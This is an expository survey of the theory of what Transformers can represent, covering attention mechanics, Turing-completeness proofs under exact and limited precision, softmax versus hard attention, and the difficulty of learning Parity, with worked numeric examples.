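# What Transformers can and cannot represent: Turing completeness, approximation depth and the detection of triples

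## The Transformer and what it means to represent a function

A Transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of items and returns one vector for each of them. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation, and nearly every large language model since has used some version of it. The best-known theorems about which functions a Transformer can compute seem to conflict. A Transformer can carry out any computation, and it can approximate any continuous function on sequences, yet a single layer of modest size cannot identify which triples in a list of integers sum to zero. Most of the difficulty in reading these theorems comes from their different assumptions.

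### Tokens, attention and layers

The items of the sequence are tokens. In a language model a token is a word or a piece of one, and the vocabulary of the 2017 English–German model held about 37,000 of them. A lookup table turns each token into a vector of d numbers, called its embedding, and the network works only with vectors from then on. The embeddings of an input of N tokens form the rows of a matrix X with N rows and d columns.

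Each layer changes X in two steps. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. Three matrices of learned numbers, Q, K and V, turn every row of X into three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of token i's query with token j's key (multiply entry by entry, then add up) gives a score for that pair. Softmax turns the N scores of token i into positive weights that sum to one, by replacing each score s with e^s and dividing by the total. Token i's output is the average of all N values under those weights. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023), in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, write the whole step as

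softmax(XQKᵀXᵀ)XV

where softmax works on each row separately. Q and K have m columns each. This m, the embedding dimension of the attention step, is the length of the vectors that the scores compare, and several of the bounds turn on it. Vaswani and colleagues also divide every score by √m, because the dot product of two random vectors has a variance that grows with m, and they suspected that large scores push softmax into a region where training signals all but vanish. The factor makes no difference to what a network can represent, since Q can absorb it.

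Each such unit is called a head. A layer runs H heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, and adds their outputs. The original design joins the outputs end to end and multiplies by one more matrix, which is equivalent. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads with m = 64 on token vectors of length 512.

The second step, the feed-forward step, consists of two matrix multiplications with the nonlinearity max(0, x) between them. It applies the same weights to each token separately, so no information passes between tokens in this step. Both steps have a residual connection, which adds the step's input to its output, so a step that outputs zero leaves its token unchanged. Real models also rescale the vectors (layer normalisation). Many proofs leave this out, although Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, warn that it can drastically change the power of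 the architecture, depending on how one models it. The number of layers is called the depth, written L or D.

Sanford and colleagues go further and let the feed-forward step be any function of a single token's vector. They base this on the dimensions of real models. The largest GPT-3 model had a context of 2,048 tokens and feed-forward steps 12,288 numbers wide, but its heads compared vectors of length 128, so the bottleneck is communication between tokens. The assumption makes an impossibility proof stronger, because the proof then holds for every possible feed-forward step, but it makes a construction weaker, because the function it uses may require a very large network to compute.

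### One attention step by hand

Take three tokens with vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1), and one head with m = 1. Let Q return the first entry of a vector, K the second, and V three times the first plus six times the second.

| Token | Query | Key | Value | Scores against tokens 1, 2, 3 | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.155, 0.422, 0.422 | 8.07 |
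| 2: (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 6 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 7.00 |
| 3: (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 12 | 0, 2, 2 | 0.063, 0.468, 0.468 | 8.62 |

For token 1, the exponentials of the scores are 1, 2.718 and 2.718, which sum to 6.437. Dividing each by this sum gives weights of 0.155, 0.422 and 0.422, so the output is 0.155 × 3 + 0.422 × 6 + 0.422 × 12 = 8.07. Token 2 has a query of zero, so all its scores are equal and its output is the average of the values. Token 3's query is twice as large as token 1's, which widens the gap between its scores and reduces the weight on the token with the lowest score.

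With a query of 10, the weight on token 1 drops to about 0.00002 and the output is 8.9999. As the query grows, the output approaches 9, the average of the two values whose scores tie for the maximum. Attention that computes this limit directly is called hard attention. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, distinguish average-hard attention, which shares the weight among tied positions (output 9 here), from leftmost-hard attention, which takes only the first of them (output 6). Softmax never gives any position a weight of exactly zero, but scaling up the scores brings it arbitrarily close to average-hard attention, a fact that Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019) use in *Are Transformers Universal Approximators of Sequence-to-Sequence Functions?*

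Theorists like hard attention because it makes the computation discrete, but real models use softmax, which can average over all positions. Single-position attention excludes this averaging, and a Transformer that uses it cannot decide, for bit strings of arbitrary length, whether there are more ones than zeros. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained small softmax Transformers on this task with strings of up to 32 bits, and the networks solved it at 256 bits.

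### Why order needs extra information

Swapping tokens 1 and 3 in the example changes the outputs to 8.62, 7.00 and 8.07, which are the original values with the first and third swapped. This happens because the score of a pair depends only on the two vectors, not their positions, and a sum is the same in any order. Yun and colleagues prove in a few lines that reordering the input always reorders the output in the same way, a property called permutation equivariance. Let P be a matrix that reorders rows, and write S for the scores XQKᵀXᵀ. The reordered input PX has scores PSPᵀ, and softmax turns these into P softmax(S) Pᵀ. Multiplying by the reordered values PXV puts PᵀP in the middle, which cancels and leaves P softmax(S)XV, the old output in the new order. The feed-forward step treats every row the same way, so it preserves the property, and so does any stack of layers.

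Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019), in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, point out that a network of this kind cannot tell abab from aabb, and so cannot recognise the strings that repeat ab. They also show that it loses absolute counts as well as order. Attention takes averages, so writing the whole input twice does not change a token's output (the first token in the example still gets 8.07). No such network can therefore distinguish a from aa, or tell whether the number of a's is even. It can still tell whether a string has more a's than b's.

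The remedy is to add a positional encoding, a vector that depends on the position i, to the embedding of the i-th token. Vaswani and colleagues used sines and cosines of i at many different wavelengths. Proofs tend to use whichever encoding makes the argument work. Strobl and colleagues list i, 1/i, 1/i² and i/N among the choices, the last of which depends on the length of the input.

### Encoders, decoders and chain of thought

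In an encoder, every token attends to every other. In a decoder, a mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, so their weights are zero. With a mask, the outputs in the example are 3, 4.5 and 8.62, because the first token receives only its own value, the second averages two values, and the third is unaffected. A mask breaks permutation equivariance even without positional encodings, since which tokens are visible now depends on position. The 2017 network was an encoder–decoder, in which one stack processed the source sentence and another generated the translation while attending to both. BERT is an encoder, while GPT, Claude, Gemini and LLaMA are decoders, which use the vector at the last position to choose the next token.

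A single pass runs the input through all the layers once. The depth fixes the number of successive steps in a pass, no matter how long the input is. Chain of thought allows more steps by adding passes. The decoder computes a token, appends it to the input, and makes another pass over the longer sequence, repeating this as often as allowed before it answers. It carries information from one pass to the next only through the written tokens.

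Parity, deciding whether a string of bits has an even number of ones, illustrates the gain. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, a decoder can write the running result 1, 1, 0, 1, where 1 means "odd so far". It can compute each new token from just the previous one and a single bit of the input. Altabaa and colleagues saw a similar gap in large models. Five pretrained language models with reasoning switched off succeeded robustly only on tasks that amount to spotting a single item in a list. GPT-5 with reasoning on solved most of the tasks in the suite up to size 128, with exceptions in bracket matching, binary addition and one retrieval task.

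### Precision and rates of growth

Precision, p, is the number of bits that store each number in the network. In practice it is fixed, and Sanford and colleagues mention modern networks that use four bits or even two. Theorists also study infinite precision, which means exact arithmetic, and log precision, where p grows with the logarithm of N. Log precision lets a head average evenly over N tokens, a justification that Strobl and colleagues credit to Merrill and Sabharwal. Such a head gives each token a weight of 1/N. If p stays fixed while N grows, that weight eventually rounds to zero and the average is lost. Log precision needs few extra bits, since about 20 are enough to write down one millionth.

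The bounds use asymptotic notation. A quantity is O(g(N)) if it stays below some constant times g(N) for all large N, and Ω(g(N)) if it stays above some positive constant times g(N). Attention computes N² scores with m multiplications each, so it takes O(N²m) operations. N^Ω(1) means at least N raised to some fixed positive power. Sanford and colleagues ask what a Transformer can do when its size, the product of m, p, H and the depth, grows more slowly than any such power, as a logarithm does. When N is a million, its base-2 logarithm is about 20 and its square root is 1,000. Because the notation omits constants, a bound of this type may not rule anything out at a given length.

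### What a theorem about representation settles

A Transformer represents a function if some setting of its weights computes it. Training may not find that setting, and the standard example is Parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. For strings of eight bits, one head that measures the fraction of ones, followed by a feed-forward step that stores the right answer for each of the nine possible counts, would solve the task perfectly. There are only 256 such strings, yet when Altabaa and colleagues trained four-layer networks on 65,536 examples, accuracy on the training examples was between 49.7% and 59.1%, hardly better than guessing.

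*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) partly explains this. Flipping any bit of a string changes its parity. The paper proves that a randomly initialised Transformer almost surely computes a less sensitive function: for all large enough lengths, there are many strings on which single flips have little effect. The set of weights that compute Parity at every length therefore has zero volume. Because the theorem concerns randomly initialised Transformers and long inputs, it is only limited evidence about strings of eight bits. It also rules out the function that copies the first bit.

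So a proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will find them. A proof that there are none is more useful in practice, because it rules out success by training too. This fits the comparison of seven theories by Altabaa and colleagues, in which predictions that a task is hard came true much more often than predictions that it is easy.

Another weakness of the eight-bit solution is that it works only for eight bits. A string of N bits has N + 1 possible counts, so the stored table has to grow with N, and each length needs a separate network. This is a much weaker result than one network for all lengths, and papers do not always make clear which they have. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) notes that an earlier construction for Parity by Chiang and Cholak relied on the encoding i/N, which changes with the length of the input, and that ordinary gradient training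 cannot use such designs.

A Turing machine is one object for all input lengths, whereas a Boolean circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so circuit theorists study families with one circuit per length. In *Position*, Cui, Wei and He (2026) criticize the whole literature on Turing completeness, arguing that a proof which lets the context window or the precision grow with the input is about a family of Transformers rather than a single one. Kolaitis and Sengupta take the opposite convention and do not count the input length as a parameter of the network, just as nobody counts it for a finite automaton. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) falls in between, since the precision and nearly all the weights stay fixed and only the window and the positional encoding change with the input length. In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues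 (2026) prove that if nothing grows with the input, one network of fixed precision cannot even do arithmetic on expressions of every length.

This dispute is partly about what "Turing complete" means. A network with a fixed window and fixed precision has finitely many possible inputs, so it is not Turing complete by itself, and neither is a laptop with fixed memory. It is therefore useful to check what each proof allows to grow. Strobl and colleagues rank three concessions from mildest to strongest: a positional encoding that depends on N, weights that depend on N, and a number of weights that depends on N.

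Results also differ in whether they are exact. Yun and colleagues measure a network's error by an integral over all inputs, so a network can count as close to its target and still be badly wrong on a small region. On yes-or-no tasks, a network may classify every string correctly while the margin between its "yes" and its "no" shrinks towards zero as strings get longer, until rounding erases it. Kövér and colleagues therefore count a function as recognised only if the margin stays above a fixed value.

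The three main results differ on nearly all of this. Pérez and colleagues prove that one encoder–decoder with fixed weights can simulate a given Turing machine exactly on inputs of every length, provided that it has exact arithmetic, average-hard attention and as many output steps as the computation takes. Yun and colleagues prove an approximate result for softmax attention in a single pass, using a separate network for each input length and error tolerance. Their construction needs exponentially many layers. Sanford and colleagues show that, in one layer, a single small head can find pairs of integers that sum to zero modulo M (Match2), but for triples (Match3) the number of heads or the embedding dimension must grow as a power of N. This bound applies at each length separately, so neither using a different network for each length nor better training avoids it. The two positive results do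 not establish whether training would find the weights they describe.

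## Simulating a Turing machine with exact arithmetic

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It works on a tape, a row of cells that starts at cell 0 and continues to the right without end, so it has unlimited memory, unlike any physical computer. Each cell holds one symbol from a finite alphabet Σ. A head is on one cell at a time, and the machine is always in one of a finite set Q of states. The program is a finite transition table δ that lists, for every pair of a state and a symbol, a new state, a symbol to write and a direction, left or right. In each step the machine looks up its state and the symbol under the head, writes the listed symbol in the current cell, changes to the new state and moves the head one cell in the listed direction. It accepts its input if it ever enters one of a few final states.

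A type of network is Turing complete if, for every Turing machine, some network of that type performs the same computation. Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic (2021) make this precise for yes-or-no questions about strings in *Attention is Turing Complete*, the journal version of their 2019 paper. The network takes the string as input, starts from a fixed seed vector and produces output vectors one after another. It accepts the string if it eventually produces a vector from a set of final vectors. The embedding and the test for final vectors must both be computable in polynomial time, because the definition would be worthless if either could perform the hard part of the computation.

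They prove that for every Turing machine M, some encoder–decoder with one encoder layer and three decoder layers accepts exactly the strings that M accepts. Its vectors have 2|Q| + 4|Σ| + 11 entries, where |Q| and |Σ| are the numbers of M's states and symbols. Each machine gets its own network, but the network for a universal Turing machine can run any program without a change to its weights, because a universal machine takes another machine's transition table as part of its input and runs it.

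### A record of moves in place of a tape

A Transformer has no tape, which is an obstacle to simulating a Turing machine. Its only memory between passes is the tokens it has output, and in this proof each token comes from a finite vocabulary, so no single token can hold a tape of growing length.

Pérez and colleagues simulate a Turing machine by letting each output token represent one step. Token i holds the state at step i, the symbol under the head and the direction of the previous move. The tokens do not store the tape itself. The lecture chapter *Transformers with intermediate steps* describes them as a record of changes to the tape, from which the network reconstructs cells as needed. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) likewise treats the generated string as a sequential memory.

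The record is enough to recover the head's position and the tape's contents. The position is the sum of all the moves so far, counting a move to the right as +1 and a move to the left as −1. Each cell holds the symbol the machine last wrote there, or its original content if the machine has never visited it.

The proof assumes that the machine starts on a blank cell 0, with an input of n symbols in cells 1 to n, and first moves its head once across the input. One can rewrite any Turing machine to behave like this. The machine therefore reads the i-th input symbol in step i, for i from 1 to n, and once it has read the input, every unvisited cell holds the blank symbol #.

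### What each layer does

For the j-th input token, the encoder outputs a key containing the position j and a value containing the symbol. The positional encoding of position i consists of the numbers 1, i, 1/i and 1/i². Decoder token i gets the encoding of position i + 1 because the seed is token 0.

The first decoder layer fetches input and applies the transition table. Token i's query contains i + 1, and its score against input token j is −|j − (i + 1)|. This score is highest at j = i + 1, so the layer copies the input symbol for the next step. When the input has run out, the layer keeps copying the last symbol, which the network later discards. Throughout the proof, attention uses minus the absolute value of the dot product instead of the ordinary dot product, so it selects the key whose dot product with the query is closest to zero.

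The feed-forward step then has to look up the machine's next action in a table. States and symbols are one-hot vectors, which have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. For example, suppose there are three states and three symbols, and the machine is in the second state with the second symbol under the head. The network makes three copies of the state vector, one for each symbol, and adds 1 to every entry in the copy for the current symbol. This gives (0, 1, 0), (1, 2, 1), (0, 1, 0). It then subtracts 1 from every entry and clamps the results to the range from 0 to 1. The 2 becomes 1 and the other eight entries become 0, which gives a one-hot vector for the state-symbol pair. The machine's whole program is stored in one weight matrix with |Q||Σ| rows, one for each pair. Multiplying the one-hot vector by this matrix selects the row that contains the new state, the symbol to write and the move.

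The second decoder layer locates the head by averaging its moves. All queries and keys are set to zero, so every score is equal and the output is a plain average of the values, which are the moves. For token i, the average covers i + 1 moves and equals c(i+1)/(i+1), where c(i+1) is the cell where the head will be next. Attention only averages, so it can't produce the sum c(i+1) itself. The layer also averages the moves shifted by one step, which gives c(i)/(i+1).

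The third decoder layer searches the record for the last visit to cell c(i+1). This is the most delicate part of the proof, and the reason for including 1/i and 1/i² in the positional encoding. The layer builds its queries and keys from these numbers and the two averages, so that the dot product of token i's query with token j's key is

εᵢεⱼ(c(i+1) − c(j) + εᵢεⱼ/3), where εₖ = 1/(k+1).

If the head was on another cell at step j, the two positions differ by at least 1, and the product has an absolute value of at least ⅔εᵢ². If it was on the correct cell, the difference is zero and the remainder is at most ⅓εᵢ². Attention therefore always selects a token for the correct cell, since its product is smaller in absolute value. Among several such tokens, the one with the largest j has the smallest product, so attention selects the latest visit and copies the symbol written then.

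If the machine has never visited the cell, the cell must lie to the right of all visited cells, and the formula then selects the newest token, j = i. The head moves in every step, so an earlier visit to the cell can never be at j = i. The network can therefore detect a new cell and fill in a blank. A final feed-forward function selects the input symbol, the blank or the result of the search, and combines it with the new state and the move to form the next output token.

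The vector is just long enough to store all this. It has two slots for states (current and next) and four for symbols (under the head, just written, from the input and from the search). The other eleven entries hold moves, averages, indices and the positional encoding.

### Four steps of a small machine

Take a machine with two working states, A and B, one final state, and the symbols #, 1 and x. It starts in state A and has this transition table:

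| State | Symbol | New state | Writes | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | # | B | # | right |
| B | 1 | B | x | right |
| B | # | A | # | left |
| A | x | final | x | right |

The machine replaces ones with x's, turns back at the first blank and accepts if it finds an x. It accepts every string of one or more ones. On the empty string it shuttles between cells 0 and 1 for ever. The simulating network has vectors of 29 entries, and 19 different output tokens are enough. On the input 1, the run goes as follows:

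| Step | State | Head at cell | Symbol under head | Source of the symbol | Writes | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 0 | # | seed | # | +1 |
| 1 | B | 1 | 1 | input token 1 | x | +1 |
| 2 | B | 2 | # | new cell, so blank | # | −1 |
| 3 | A | 1 | x | written in step 1 | x | +1 |
| 4 | final | 2 | # | written in step 2 | | |

For token 1, the symbol comes straight from the input. For token 2, the two moves so far are both +1, so their average is 2/2 = 1 and the next cell is 2. The head has been on cells 0 and 1, and the dot products are 1.083 and 0.271. The newest token's dot product is closest to zero, so cell 2 is new and its symbol is a blank.

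Token 3 depends on the search. The first decoder layer looks up state B with symbol # and finds state A, symbol # and move −1. The second averages +1, +1 and −1, which gives 1/3, so the next cell is 1. The third compares this cell with the cells of steps 0, 1 and 2 and gets dot products of 0.370, 0.009 and −0.107. The dot product for step 1 is closest to zero, and the machine wrote x in that step, so token 3 contains state A, symbol x and move −1. One more pass produces a token with the final state, and the network accepts.

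### Where hard attention and exact fractions come in

With softmax, the search would fail even on this small example. Softmax turns the three scores, −0.370, −0.009 and −0.107, into weights of 0.27, 0.38 and 0.35. Since the machine wrote # in steps 0 and 2 and x in step 1, the layer would return a blend of 62% # and 38% x instead of x. Average-hard attention puts all the weight on step 1, so it returns x.

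The other attention steps are much more robust. Averaging the moves gives the same result under softmax because all the scores are equal. In the input lookup, the highest score exceeds the next by at least 1 at any length, and a fixed scaling factor can make that gap as large as needed.

In the search, by contrast, the gap shrinks as the run goes on. After 1,000 steps, the dot products for two visits to the same cell can differ by as little as 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁵. A rounding error of that size can make the network fetch an outdated symbol, and the mistake carries into every later token. Pérez and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that every weight and every intermediate value is an exact fraction. This assumption rules out softmax and the sine and cosine encodings of the original Transformer, because their values are generally irrational.

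Part of this fragility comes from the particular formula. Chiang, Rawski and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers and Turing Machines*, give a version for a decoder without an encoder, the design used in today's language models. It uses the ordinary dot product and a positional encoding with the terms 1/(i+1), 1, i and i². To look up position h, it scores position j as 2hj − j², a parabola that peaks at j = h and is lower by at least 1 at every other integer. A small bonus that grows with j settles ties in favour of the latest visit. After 1,000 steps the smallest gap between scores is around a thousandth, far larger than 10⁻¹⁵. The gap still shrinks, though, and by then the encoding contains numbers near a million.

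Pérez and colleagues show that the precision of the arithmetic only has to grow with log T for a machine that stops within T steps, because such a machine never gets past cell T. In *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) have since used a different route to prove completeness with softmax attention instead of hard attention.

### The number of output steps has no limit

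The network's weights, vector length and four layers stay fixed during the computation. Each pass through the three decoder layers advances the machine by one step and outputs the result as a token for the next pass. A machine that runs for a million steps takes a million passes through the same layers, so the network's depth does not limit the length of the computation.

The simulation is slow. Each token attends to all the earlier tokens, so simulating T steps means computing about T²/2 attention scores in each layer that searches or averages over the record. For a million steps, that is about 5 × 10¹¹ scores in each of these layers, while the Turing machine does a million table lookups.

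In general, no computable function of the input can limit how many tokens the network produces before it halts. If such a limit existed for the steps of every Turing machine, one could decide whether a machine halts by running it up to the limit, and Turing proved that no procedure decides this for all machines. The network accepts a string if a final token ever appears, and on other strings it may produce tokens forever. In this sense the theorem covers the decidable languages and also every other recursively enumerable language, where some machine accepts all the right strings but may never stop on the wrong ones.

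The conclusion depends entirely on these extra passes. Chiang and colleagues stress that a Transformer can simulate a Turing machine by writing out its steps, but "not if the answer is required immediately." *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a decoder's gains depend closely on how many steps it may take.

In the theorem, one set of weights handles strings of every length because the arithmetic uses exact fractions. Qiao and colleagues list the theorem among results for inputs of bounded length, but that description fits the version in which precision grows with log T, not the theorem itself.

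### Why the simulation needs order

The proof uses positions throughout. Without them, the network could not fetch the input symbols in sequence or distinguish a recent visit to a cell from an old one. The first problem would affect any encoder–decoder of this kind, whatever its weights, because attention to the encoder depends on order only through positions.

Fixed precision also limits the network's ability to distinguish positions. A positional encoding with a fixed number of bits has only finitely many values, so in a long enough input two positions i < j share the same one. If a string consists of a's followed by b's, with the changeover between i and j, swapping the tokens at i and j gives the encoder the same vectors in a different order, and the decoder computes the same outputs. The network therefore gives the same answer for a sorted string and an unsorted one, although a Turing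 machine can distinguish them. Pérez and colleagues argue similarly that at fixed precision the encoding only enlarges the input alphabet, and conclude that their Transformer is then no longer Turing complete.

A mask can also supply order. This is the main finding of *On the Computational Power of Transformers and its Implications in Sequence Modeling* (Bhattamishra, Patel and Goyal, 2020), which reaches it through a different, shorter proof of Turing completeness.

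### Simulating a recurrent network instead

A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a vector, called its hidden state, after each one. Siegelmann and Sontag proved in the 1990s that recurrent networks with exact arithmetic are Turing complete, so Transformers are also Turing complete if they can imitate these networks.

Siegelmann and Sontag store the tape in the hidden state as two stacks of bits, each encoded as a single fraction x. In base 4, the digit 3 stands for the bit 1 and the digit 1 for the bit 0, so the stack 101 becomes 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 0.859375. A feed-forward network can read the top bit by computing 4x − 2, which is 1.4375 here, and clamping it to the range from 0 to 1, which gives 1. It can then remove this 1 by computing 4x − 3, which gives 0.4375, the code for 01.

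In Bhattamishra and colleagues' construction, each decoder output contains the recurrent network's current hidden state. Attention to the encoder fetches the next input symbol, using the same score −|j − (t + 1)| as before, and the feed-forward step computes the new hidden state. The decoder does not search through past tokens, because its latest output already contains the whole tape. One encoder layer, one decoder layer and a single head are enough, and the only positional information is the position i.

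This proof is simpler, but it is further from how a language model works. A language model's outputs come from a finite vocabulary, and Pérez and colleagues explicitly impose this restriction. In this proof, each output is instead a vector of exact fractions with no limit on their length. Each bit on a stack requires two bits of precision, so a tape with 1,000 bits needs numbers of about 2,000 bits. In the earlier proof, the history of tokens stores the tape, and precision grows only logarithmically.

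The version without positional encodings replaces positions with proportions. At step t the decoder attends evenly to the first t + 1 input tokens, counting a start marker #, and so measures the share of each symbol among them. It then compares these shares with those of the previous step. Only the symbol that has just arrived can have gained. For the input #aba, the shares of #, a and b develop like this:

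| Tokens visible | Share of # | Share of a | Share of b | Symbol with a larger share than before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| # | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| #a | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | a |
| #ab | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | b |
| #aba | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | a |

The changes in the shares, with negative values set to zero, become the query for a second decoder layer, which attends to all visible copies of the symbol whose share rose. These copies all have the same value, so their average is that symbol's embedding, and the network recovers the current input without locating its position. The start marker is essential because, in a string of only a's, the share of a would otherwise stay at 1. With the marker, it rises from 1/2 to 2/3 and so on. This version also works with the ordinary dot product, though it still needs hard attention and exact arithmetic.

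The mask here also hides later input tokens from the decoder's attention to the encoder, so each decoding step reveals exactly one new symbol. In a normal encoder–decoder, such as a translation model, the decoder sees the whole source sentence from the start. The result therefore shows that a mask which advances one token at a time contains all the order information a Turing machine needs, not that order is dispensable.

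Decoder-only Transformers already have such a mask. Merrill and Sabharwal later simulated a Turing machine in one without positional encodings. Strobl and colleagues describe the Merrill and Sabharwal model as a standard Transformer whose input only has to begin with a start marker, but *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2025) lists several changes it makes to the usual design, including average-hard attention, a mask that hides the current token as well as later ones, and an extra linear map before layer normalisation. According to the same paper, existing completeness proofs typically change the standard architecture.

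Bhattamishra and colleagues also found that most parts of the network are replaceable in the simulation, but the residual connection around the decoder's attention to the encoder is not. Without it, the feed-forward step receives only an average of encoder values, and with n input tokens hard attention can form at most 2ⁿ − 1 different averages. The decoder then has no way to pass on its own earlier results, so it cannot count indefinitely.

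They tested this by training one-layer networks to read a number and output the next five. The full network scored 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with the correct output. The network without this connection scored 0; given 42, it output 27 five times. It scored 99.7 on copying, which needs no memory of earlier outputs. On German–English translation, an intermediate case, removing the connection lowered the score from 32.9 to 24.1.

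## Turing completeness with limited precision and softmax attention

The simulation by Pérez and colleagues needs exact fractions and attention that can put all its weight on one position. Real models round their numbers to 16 bits or fewer and use softmax. Both differences do more harm as the input gets longer.

Softmax gives some weight to every position, so the weight on the relevant position shrinks as the number of positions grows. Suppose one token scores 10 higher than all the others, which have equal scores. Among n tokens, its weight is e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + n − 1), which is 0.96 for 1,000 tokens and 0.02 for a million. Rounding also affects positional encodings, because an encoding with a fixed number of bits must eventually repeat.

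### Why one network with fixed precision fails

Qiao and colleagues address these two concerns with a proof about arithmetic. Their network is a decoder with softmax attention and the rotary positional encoding common in today's models, which rotates queries and keys by an angle proportional to their position. The network keeps q decimal places in every number and treats anything above 10^q as infinite. Its chain of thought can be any length.

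The sums 1, 1+1, 1+1+1 and so on all have different answers. The proof shows that for a long enough sum, removing a certain number of "+1" blocks does not change the network's output. With q decimal places, every rotation angle is a whole multiple of 10^−q, so the encoding repeats with some period C. The proof compares a sum of k blocks with one of k − C blocks. Each token in the extra blocks has more than 10^(2q) duplicates elsewhere in the sum, with the same vector and the same relative position after rounding.

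If the softmax exponentials for the extra tokens all round to zero, these tokens contribute nothing. If one of them doesn't, each duplicate of its token adds at least 10^−q to softmax's denominator, which then exceeds 10^q and overflows to infinity. Dividing by infinity gives zero, so the head outputs zero for both sums. In either case, the head's output is the same for both sums. The same argument applies to each successive layer and then to each successive output token, so the network gives the same answer to two different sums.

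The second case depends on that particular overflow rule and involves enormous lengths. With four decimal places, the period can be about 62,800, and the proof then uses more than six trillion blocks per layer. The proof establishes what happens on inputs of unbounded length and has little relevance to a context of a million tokens.

Any positive result must therefore let something grow, or change the attention.

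### A longer window instead of more bits

*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, by Li and Wang, keeps the number of bits in the weights constant and lets the context window (the number of most recent tokens the network can attend to) grow. The network has one layer and one head and uses hard attention.

Li and Wang simulate a Post machine, which stores its data in a queue instead of on a tape. At each step, the machine removes the oldest symbol, looks up that symbol and its current state, and adds a new symbol at the other end. A Post machine can imitate a Turing machine by cycling the tape's contents through the queue. A Transformer's context window behaves like a queue because the oldest token drops out each time a new one is added.

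A machine that adds 1 to a binary number shows how this works. The number is written with its lowest digit first, and the machine starts in the state "carry". In that state it replaces a 1 with a 0 and keeps carrying, or replaces a 0 with a 1 and stops carrying. After that it copies whatever it reads. The number 3 is written as 1, 1, 0, and an end marker # is the last token in the window of four.

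| Oldest token in the window | State of the newest token | New token | New state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | carry | 0 | carry |
| 1 | carry | 0 | carry |
| 0 | carry | 1 | copy |
| # | copy | # | halt |

The window now holds 0, 0, 1, #, which is the number 4. For each new token, the network needs only the oldest symbol in the window and the state stored in the newest token. The positional encoding gives the oldest position a score of 2, the newest a score of 1 and every other position 0, so hard attention selects the oldest. The residual connection supplies the newest token's state, and the feed-forward step looks up the transition. A longer number needs a longer window, so the encoding must then give the score of 2 to a position further back.

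The window has to be as long as the tape the machine uses, but it doesn't have to be as long as the running time. Li and Wang prove that constant-size Transformers with a window proportional to s(n) solve exactly the same decision problems as Turing machines with memory proportional to s(n), provided that s(n) is at least the input length n. The construction above shows that the Transformers can simulate the Turing machines. Conversely, a Turing machine can simulate such a Transformer by keeping the last s(n) tokens in a buffer and computing the next one. Constant-size Transformers with windows of polynomial length can therefore solve every decision problem solvable in polynomial memory, including Sokoban puzzles, for which the known methods can take exponential time.

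The simulation is slow because a queue gives access to only one end, so one step of the Turing machine may require a full rotation of the queue. A run of t steps on s cells takes on the order of t·s tokens, or about a billion for a million steps on 1,000 cells. Li and Wang leave open whether t tokens would be enough.

Someone also has to choose the window before the run starts, because the encoding depends on it. No procedure can choose a large enough window for every machine and input, because a computable bound on memory would solve the halting problem, as would one on the number of steps. In practice one would try a window and restart with a larger one if it overflowed.

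*Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) builds a single Transformer of constant size that can compute any computable function described in its prompt, so each program does not need its own network. The weights take a constant number of bits, but according to Cui and colleagues the intermediate values need precision that grows with the logarithm of the combined length of the input and output. The construction also relies on hard attention and an unbounded context window.

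### Softmax attention that counts

With softmax, the network for the Post machine would fail at an ordinary length. If the oldest position in a window of 1,000 tokens scores 2, one other scores 1 and the remaining 998 score 0, softmax gives the oldest position 0.7% of the weight. Jiang and colleagues address this with a proof that mostly avoids looking up single positions and a model that multiplies every score by log n, where n is the current length. A position that leads every other by 2 then gets n² times the weight of each, or 99.9% of the total among 1,000 tokens.

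The transformers simulate counter machines, which have a state and a few counters but no tape. A counter machine can add to or subtract from a counter and test whether it is zero, and with enough counters it can compute anything a Turing machine can. The chain of thought lists the transitions taken so far. To find a counter's value, the network counts how often each transition occurs in the list, multiplies each count by the change that transition makes to the counter, and adds the results to the starting value. Neither the order of the list nor the dilution of softmax attention matters, because the head that counts spreads its weight evenly over the list anyway.

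The example checks whether a string has an even number of a's. The machine starts with the number of a's in a counter, subtracts 2 while the value is positive, and accepts at zero. On aaaa, the network writes the "subtract 2" token twice. Four a's minus 2 for each of these tokens gives zero, so the network then writes the accepting token. On aaa, the value goes from 3 to 1 to −1, where no rule applies, so the network rejects.

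Attention returns these counts as fractions of the sequence length, so a counter value of 1 among a million tokens becomes one millionth. The model therefore allows the feed-forward layer to use a step function that turns any positive number, however small, into 1. Standard feed-forward layers can only approximate this function, but they can do so as closely as needed at any given length.

Counting alone is enough for some languages. Jiang and colleagues prove that with a causal mask and no positional encoding, these networks recognise every recursively enumerable language in each of the following classes:

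- languages over a single letter, such as the strings whose length is prime;
- languages in which the letters come in fixed blocks, such as some a's, then b's, then c's, with as many c's as the product of the other two numbers;
- languages in which only the number of each letter matters and not the order.

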